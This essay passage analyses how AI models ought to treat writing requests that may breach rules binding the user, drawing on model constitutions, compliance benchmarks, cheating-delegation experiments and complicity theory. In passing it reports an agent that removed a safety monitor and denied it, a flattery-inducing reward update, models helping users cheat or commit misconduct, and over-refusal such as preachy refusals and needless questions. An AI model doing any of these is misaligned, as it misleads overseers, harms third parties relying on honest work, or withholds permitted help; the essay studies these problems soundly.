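Under this test, the city official can let Claude organise memos for the rest of their career, if they are happy never to get better at it. A student who enrolled to learn how to argue would probably regret having Claude do all the arguing. But a student who only wants the degree might, on reflection, endorse having Claude write every essay, and their teachers would be just as misled. The test is a reasonable way to protect users from dependence they would regret, but it doesn't protect the people who rely on what they write.

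The constitution's very strict honesty rules don't fill that gap, because they cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Claude can write a persuasive essay for a user without lying, even if the essay argues for something Claude wouldn't say on its own behalf. If a student hands in the essay as their own work, the student is making that claim, not Claude. So when a user will sign the text, Claude mostly has to consider whether it could harm others, and weigh that along with everything else.

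The constitution allows Claude to consider the teacher's interests. Askell and colleagues distinguish between the people whose instructions Claude should follow and other people whose interests it should consider. They also rank being ethical above being helpful, so Claude could decline to help a student who announces a plan to deceive an examiner. But they insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm, so a mere suspicion that a request is homework would be a poor reason for Claude to refuse it.

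Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Under either approach, an assistant given an ordinary request to tidy a paragraph will probably do so without asking what the paragraph is for.

### Study modes and who can switch them off

Companies have also built products for students who want to learn. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that responds with questions and hints instead of a finished answer. Anthropic and Google introduced similar features that year.

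When study mode launched, students could switch it on or off in the middle of a conversation. A student who gets impatient with the hints can return to the ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer, so study mode works best for those who already want to do the work themselves.

A school can set firmer limits by having its own tutoring app built on a model. Developers outrank users in OpenAI's chain of command, so if the developer tells the model to give only hints, it is supposed to do so even when a student begs for the solution. Hints of this kind prevented most of the harm in the Turkish experiment. However, students can get around the app's limits by opening an ordinary chatbot in another window.

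### How well models follow their makers' rules

A behaviour document affects a model only through training, which is imprecise. Anthropic has Claude produce some of the training material, such as conversations where the constitution might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic warns readers to keep in mind "this gap between intention and reality". OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported a week before the new edition came out that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

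In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Virginia Tech tried to measure how well AI models follow their developers' published rules. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each rule from three developers. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", for example, it wrote about a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts for each rule, gave them to 16 models, and had language models judge whether each response followed the rule. The table shows how a leading model from each developer did on that developer's own rules, averaged over three judges.

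| Developer | Rules | Prompts | Model | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% |

These percentages don't show how often the models broke the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts of varying difficulty, including some likely to cause failures. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4.1's score is 79%. The comparison is also unfair to Google, because its rules came from a 2022 paper on an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, not a document written for Gemini.

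Newer models have replaced all 16, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their documents. The newer models may do better, but that isn't guaranteed. In the same tests, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less consistently than the older GPT-4o did, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's less consistently than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a refusal should usually be one sentence and never preachy. GPT models mostly followed these rules, while Ahmed and colleagues found that many of Claude's refusals were long and could sound judgemental. A student whose course allows AI would find a short, mistaken refusal annoying and a lecture on academic integrity worse.

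Training can also push a model away from its maker's rules. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery. Ahmed and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of reward could easily favour finished essays over hints, because a student with a deadline is more likely to be pleased with the essay.

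The evidence on editing is more direct. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked small models for minimal or grammar-only edits, the models went well beyond what was asked. Anthropic's example about flow is meant to prevent this sort of overreach.

The best-known experiments on dishonest requests involved reporting die rolls rather than writing essays. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, they could tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to lie. Only 12 to 16% then asked for completely honest reports.

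In other experiments, researchers gave human agents and language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions that people had written in ordinary language. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models complied far more often than the human agents did. Adding a warning made the models comply less often, and an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own message tended to work best, though users who want to cheat are unlikely to add one.

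Those models have also been superseded, and a better-trained model could learn to refuse an instruction to report a six when the die shows a two, because the instruction is openly dishonest. But a request for 1,500 words on congestion charges isn't openly dishonest, so a model that refused every instruction that was would still write the essay for a student who didn't mention the ban on using AI.

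## What should an assistant do when a request may break a rule that binds the user?

An assistant asked for an essay without any context usually can't tell whether writing it would help someone cheat, because it doesn't know whether the user is a student, whether any rule forbids the help, or whether the user will hand in the text or only learn from it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with its output. The model also rarely knows what safeguards exist outside the conversation, such as an oral exam on the finished essay.

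Users can explain their requests, but the assistant cannot verify what they say. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, gives the example of a reference letter that asserts achievements only the user can vouch for.

Ignorance doesn't explain every failure, though. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models 1,080 requests for help that would violate research integrity standards. When asked directly, the models identified 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct, but they refused only 33% of those requests when asked to carry them out. These results don't prove that the models knowingly helped, since a model that recognises a problem when asked about it may not take it into account otherwise. But better information about the user would not have been enough to stop them.

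### Five situations and five responses

What an assistant can know about a rule varies a good deal from one request to the next. These five situations cover most cases:

1. *No sign of a rule.* Someone pastes in a memo and asks for a clearer version.
2. *A rule is likely.* Someone pastes in an essay question with a mark scheme and a deadline.
3. *The user states the rule.* A student says the course allows AI feedback but not AI text, then asks for a new second paragraph.
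4. *The user says they mean to deceive.* A student wants an essay that will convince a tutor they wrote it alone.
5. *The assistant itself would act.* A student asks an agent to log in and take a test.

An assistant can help fully, help and mention the rule, ask a question, offer only the kind of help the rule allows, or decline part or all of the request. The table lists a suggested response for each situation.

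| Situation | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a rule | Help fully | Most people who ask are free to have the help |
| A rule is likely | Make small edits; for a whole essay, mention the rule or ask | The user can find out what the rule is |
| The user states the rule | Offer what the rule allows, and decline to do the work being tested | The assistant no longer has to guess |
| The user means to deceive | Decline whatever would deceive someone to their cost | The assistant would be helping with a wrong it knows about |
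| The assistant would act | Decline to take the test, but help the student prepare | The assistant would be doing the wrong itself |

The hardest case is a user who states a rule and wants to break it anyway. Breaking a rule doesn't always involve substitution. If a course tests argument and bans AI, a student who has AI write the argument breaks the rule and substitutes AI's work for their own. The teacher will then believe something false about what the student can do, which is a good reason for the assistant to decline. A student who has AI correct a comma breaks the same rule, but the teacher still learns how well the student can argue. A warning is probably enough then, and the student can decide whether to take the risk.

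Teachers could fairly object that the assistant then has to guess what a course tests, and that they may have chosen a blanket ban to spare everyone from guessing. If the assistant can't tell what the course tests, it should follow the rule as the user stated it.

When a user says they want to deceive someone, the right response can change even if the requested text stays the same. Askell and colleagues want Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. Some deception is harmless, as it may be when a best man wants the guests to think he wrote his toast alone. Declining has the drawback of penalising candour, since students will soon learn not to mention the tutor they want to deceive. Even so, it would be worse for an assistant to ignore what users say about their plans.

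An assistant is more closely involved in whatever goes wrong when it acts itself. Askell and colleagues compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and consider the first more culpable. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, treats the ability to deceive outside parties while completing a task as a risk that passive AI systems don't pose. For example, an agent taking a test may have to tick a box that reads "This is my own work". The agent would then be making a false statement directly to the university, whereas a chatbot that writes an essay leaves that statement to the student.

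An assistant should tell the user which part of a task it is declining. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to deliberately write a weaker essay while implying that it is the best Claude can do. That would leave the student without a good essay or a reason to look for help elsewhere.

### When it pays to ask

Suppose the whole message is "Write a 1,500-word essay on Macbeth." Many people who send this are students, but some of their courses allow AI. Others may be teachers who want a sample to discuss in class, or adults who have just seen the play. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because how the model responds is effectively a policy for all of them.

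The following costs are invented, to show how the choice works:

- Writing the essay for someone under a ban costs 10 points.
- Refusing someone who is free to have the essay costs 6 points.
- Asking whether the essay is for a course that restricts AI costs 1 point per user, because it delays everyone.
- Half the users under a ban answer honestly and accept permitted help, at no further cost. The other half lie and get the essay. Everyone else answers truthfully and gets it too.

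If *n* of the 1,000 users are under a ban, the total loss is 10*n* from helping everyone, 6(1,000 − *n*) from refusing everyone, and 1,000 + 5*n* from asking everyone.

| Users under a ban | Help | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,400 | Help |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,500 | 4,200 | Ask |
| 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 | Refuse |

Asking is better than both helping and refusing when between 20% and about 45% of users are under a ban. Above 20%, it is better than helping because 1,000 + 5*n* is less than 10*n*. Below about 45%, it is better than refusing because 1,000 + 5*n* is less than 6,000 − 6*n*.

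A one-line reminder to check the course rules could work better than a question when bans are less common. If the reminder causes a loss of a tenth of a point per user and dissuades one in ten of those under a ban, the total loss is 100 + 9*n*. This is the lowest loss of any response when between 10% and 22.5% of users are under a ban.

These results depend heavily on how many users tell the truth. If everyone under a ban lied, asking would always be worse than helping, because it would annoy people without preventing anything. If they were all honest, asking would be best for any share from 10% to 83%. The wording of the question might therefore matter. Asking "Would you like a full essay, or help planning your own?" lets a student choose permitted help without confessing anything.

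The harm from wrongly helping also depends on the request. If someone wants only spelling corrections, that harm might be 1 point instead of 10. Asking would then do more harm than helping, even if every user were under a ban. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary questions among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

Real models show a similar trade-off. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that telling models to assess a request before responding raised the refusal rate from 58% to 87% for requests involving misconduct, but also from 2% to 6% for legitimate requests. When reminded of the principles of responsible research, the models refused 86% of requests involving misconduct and 4% of legitimate ones.

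If 100 of every 1,000 requests involved misconduct, the models without the reminder would wrongly help 42 people and wrongly refuse 18. With the reminder, they would wrongly help 14 and wrongly refuse 36. If each person wrongly helped counts for 10 penalty points and each person wrongly refused counts for 6, the reminder would reduce the total from 528 to 356. But if only 10 of the 1,000 requests involved misconduct, it would increase the total from about 161 to 252. A safeguard that works well in a tool for scientists could therefore do more harm than good in a general chatbot, where research misconduct is presumably much rarer.

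### The case for deferring to the user

A university student is usually an adult who knows the rule and will bear the punishment for breaking it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model is supposed to write it, and insisting on an ethical justification first counts as a violation. If an assistant may help with that plan, it seems odd for it to object to writing a student's essay on Macbeth.

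But autonomy mostly gives people authority over their own affairs, and a false grade also affects the teacher and the other students. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which argues that assistants should have duties to their users like those of a lawyer or doctor, suggests considering whether a harm is confined to the user or imposed on others. Under its proposal, assistants could refuse illegal or highly unethical acts but would otherwise advise users rather than act as a moral authority. *AI loyalty* (2020) reports a related worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a loyal assistant could obey the law and still violate social norms to serve its user.

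A second argument for deference is that some rules don't deserve obedience. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, describe four ways in which a rule can fail:

- The body that imposed it had no authority to do so.
- Its content is unfair, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Someone applies it unfairly, for instance by imposing it retroactively.
- It is a good rule, but this person has a compelling reason to break it.

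The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help in getting around rules, including some fair rules as a control, and tested 18 versions of current models on them. The models gave usable help with only 24.6% of the requests about defective rules, although they often discussed what was wrong with the rule before declining. They did make some distinction, since they helped with only 4.2% of the requests to evade fair rules. Grok 4 helped most often with defective rules, at 58%, but it was no better at telling them from fair ones, as it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

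These results are a good argument against refusing whenever a user mentions a rule. They are a weaker argument for ignoring bans on AI in coursework, because Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice, and few coursework bans are that clearly unjust. *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* lists three reasons a teacher might give for such a ban: using a chatbot is cheating, it deprives students of a chance to develop their abilities, and learning to write is essential to learning to think. These reasons are open to dispute but not absurd. A guest writer in Daily Nous' *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom* considers a popular alternative, having students find the errors in an AI's philosophy. The writer objects that this hardly replaces writing a whole critical essay and that students can use a second AI to find the errors.

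Some students have a strong case for an exception. Suppose a university announces a ban after students have handed in drafts they wrote with AI, or refuses a dyslexic student any help with spelling. The assistant hears only the student's account, but it can at least take that account seriously and help the student write to the university.

Easy alternatives are another reason to defer. A student who can't get an essay from one chatbot can open another, so a refusal may inconvenience the student without protecting anyone. In the Macbeth calculation, if nine in ten of the users under a ban would get the essay elsewhere, and the assistant counts only the harm it could have prevented, wrongly helping loses 1 point instead of 10. Helping then scores higher than asking or refusing as long as fewer than about 86% of users are under a ban.

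The argument that refusing is pointless because other companies' assistants would help is weaker when every company relies on it, since together they could make cheating much harder. A willing assistant may also lead people to cheat who otherwise wouldn't. In the die-roll experiments, nearly everyone who reported their own rolls was honest, but many who delegated the reporting to a machine let it cheat for them. Nils Köbis, who co-led that research, told Scientific American that people could start using AI "to do dirty tasks on [their] behalf".

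Finally, many people don't want AI companies to police morality. OpenAI says it values autonomy and intellectual freedom, and expects AI to become basic infrastructure like the internet. A company that decided which rules its billion users had to follow would have great power over them. This concern is serious when an assistant searches for possible violations or reports them. It is less serious when a student has stated the course's rule, because an assistant that follows it is applying the university's judgement, not the company's. The company still has to choose which institutions' rules its model should respect, and some institutions don't deserve that respect.

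### The case for restraint

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, distinguish many ways of being mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, some much worse than others. A summary of their book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, expresses the blame an accomplice deserves as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

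- R is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act was wrong.
- B is how bad the main wrong is.
- C is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was and how close it was to the wrong.
- S is how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A human tutor who writes an essay for a student deserves no blame if they neither knew nor should have known that the student would cheat, because R is zero. Once the student mentions the ban, R is above zero. The tutor then deserves some blame even if they don't care whether the cheating succeeds, because R × B × C is positive even when S is zero. A tutor who corrected only the commas would deserve much less blame, since both the wrong (B) and the contribution (C) would be smaller.

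The formula also bears on the argument that the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some plausible course of events. A backup assassin's contribution therefore counts even if the first assassin succeeds. So the option of using another chatbot may reduce the assistant's contribution without eliminating it.

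It is less clear who would deserve the blame when the tutor is an AI. Resnik and colleagues think current AI systems lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. If so, R would be zero however much the student revealed, and the blame would have to go to the company. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy article about harmful relationships with chatbots, argues that companies are morally responsible for such harm because they keep some control over a chatbot after releasing it and can monitor its use. That reasoning seems to apply to essays too, though a company can set a general policy much more easily than it can know what one student's teacher said.

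Companies could reply that they can't serve honest users without helping some dishonest ones. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice's contributing action is always blameworthy. That seems too harsh on a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, whom Lepora and Goodin would call complicit but blameless. Their view justifies writing the Macbeth essay when the assistant knows nothing about the user, but not when a student has just explained that the course forbids it, because the assistant could decline that request and still help everyone else.

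Restraint also protects the people who rely on a text and those who compete honestly with its author. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a teacher who fails an excellent student for wearing yellow T-shirts and gives a weak one an A because he is friends with her father. Both grades are unjust because neither depends on the student's work. An A for an essay written by AI is unjust for the same reason, and it can lower another student's mark if the teacher grades on a curve. Such cheating may be common. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that Robert Serrano, an economist at Brown University, came to suspect that a majority of his class had cheated with AI on a take-home midterm.

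The university is much better placed than an assistant to prevent cheating, but that is a poor reason for the assistant to help with it knowingly. A defender of the user could point out that the university can hold an exam in a room or question students about their essays, while an assistant can stop only the students who are honest enough to mention the rule, and that refusing them would give the less honest ones an additional advantage. This is a good reason not to rely on AI companies to protect grades. But a tutor can't excuse writing a student's essay by pointing out that the university should have held an exam, and the same applies to an assistant that knows about the rule.

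The last argument for restraint is the user's own learning. The philosopher Troy Jollimore, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Philosopher's Reflections on Teaching in a World with AI*, describes learning as the purpose of student essays. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's ability to act for themselves, includes a section on learning that deducts 7 points for giving a complete solution, 5 for giving a method that requires no thought from the user, and 4 for not asking guiding questions.

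This scoring makes sense for someone who wants to learn, but an assistant that followed it would infuriate a city official with a memo due at noon. Even a student may reasonably decide to spend the evening on chemistry instead of Shakespeare. Concern for learning is therefore the weakest of the three reasons for declining a request, though it is a good reason to offer hints first when a user says they are studying.

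### Does the kind of rule matter?

The rules that bind a writer range from a magazine's house style to an Act of Parliament. If a contributor asks an assistant to use numerals where the house style spells out numbers, the assistant should do it, perhaps with a reminder of the rule. An editor can change the numbers back in a minute, and nobody has been misled.

An honour code has a stronger claim because students promise to follow it and rely on each other to do the same. Pattison and colleagues group authorities by how freely people come under them. They class workplaces and clubs as voluntary, families as non-voluntary, and schools and professions as somewhere in between. Freely accepting a rule is a good reason to keep it, but that reason is weaker for a student who needs a particular degree to get a job and couldn't negotiate the terms.

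Professional duties often protect someone who isn't in the conversation. If a psychologist asks an assistant to write an assessment of a patient from two lines of notes, the patient can't object that the psychologist hasn't done the work. An assistant should be more careful with these duties than with an honour code, even if the user sounds confident and has far more training than a student.

Breaking a statute is illegal, and if the statute covers AI companies, as England's law on essay mills might, the company behind the assistant could be breaking it too. But laws vary widely in what they protect. One of Pattison and colleagues' cases involves a journalist trying to get around an authoritarian government's censorship, and few people would want an assistant to side with the censor. Breaking a profession's rules can also do far more harm than breaking a minor law. The kind of rule is a useful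 clue to how much harm a breach would do, but when the assistant can see who would be harmed, it should give more weight to the harm itself.

### Four requests

*Proofreading under a ban on AI.* A student pastes in the essay on congestion charges and asks the assistant to fix the spelling, adding that the course bans AI. The ban plainly covers this, and even a list of the errors would probably break it. The assistant should say so and suggest asking the teacher, who may well make an exception, especially if the student is dyslexic. If the student says the teacher has already agreed, the assistant should believe it and help. Askell and colleagues point out that people who give false context to get help take on at least part of the responsibility for any harm.

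If the student wants the corrections anyway, fixing "their" and "recieves" seems just about acceptable in a course that tests argument. The assistant should decline to fix them in a course that tests written English, and should decline to polish the sentences in either course. A philosophy teacher writing for the Prindle Institute (2025) reports that students typically draft their own work and then have AI make it sound more professional. The teacher thinks virtually every use of AI in such a course undermines the skills it teaches. That view may be too pessimistic about correcting commas, but it is not too pessimistic about polishing.

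An applicant asks for a personal statement for a nursing course and mentions only that they volunteered in a care home last summer. They haven't mentioned a rule, but there may well be one. An admissions tutor will read the statement to find out why this person wants to be a nurse. With only that one fact about the applicant, the assistant would have to invent the rest to fill a page, such as a moving conversation with a resident that never took place.

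An assistant asked to write an applicant's personal statement should first ask what they did in any relevant experience, what they found difficult and why they still want to do the job. The answers will make a better statement and ensure that the substance comes from the applicant. If they then want a draft, the assistant can write one from those answers and suggest checking the course's rules on AI. Refusing altogether would mainly hurt applicants who can't afford a tutor to do the same thing. If the applicant says the form forbids AI-written text, the assistant should comment on the applicant's own draft instead of writing one.

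A scientist uploads an unpublished paper and asks for a peer review to send to a journal. The journal received the paper in confidence, so the upload may already have broken ICMJE's confidentiality rule. The assistant can't undo the upload, but it should point out the possible breach before doing anything else.

It should also decline to write the report unless the scientist says the journal permits it. The editor chose the scientist for their expertise, and a year of the authors' work may be rejected on a judgement that no expert made. The assistant could still tidy the scientist's own comments, with any confidential details removed, if the journal allows that and the scientist discloses it. If the journal provides a secure assistant for drafting reports, the same request raises no confidentiality problem, but the scientist still has to read the paper.

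Some students now want AI to do much more than write an essay. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) covers the debate over an agent that completes and submits college homework automatically. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a New York Times report that some American students hand entire online courses to agents while they play games or scroll on their phones.

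Suppose a student tells an agent to log in and finish module 6, which has a reading, a practice quiz and a graded test. The agent can download the reading, list the deadlines and use the practice quiz to find out what the student doesn't understand. It shouldn't take the graded test unless the course allows agents to. It should explain this at the start, because a student who finds out halfway through a timed test may lose their only attempt. Under OpenAI's guidance on side effects, models should similarly favour reversible actions and avoid bad surprises.

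The agent shouldn't email the lecturer about the request either. Askell and colleagues want Claude to decline openly, as a conscientious objector within the conversation, and a student who has only asked hasn't yet cheated. If the course allows agents, this one can complete the test, but it should leave the student to tick any box about whose work it is.
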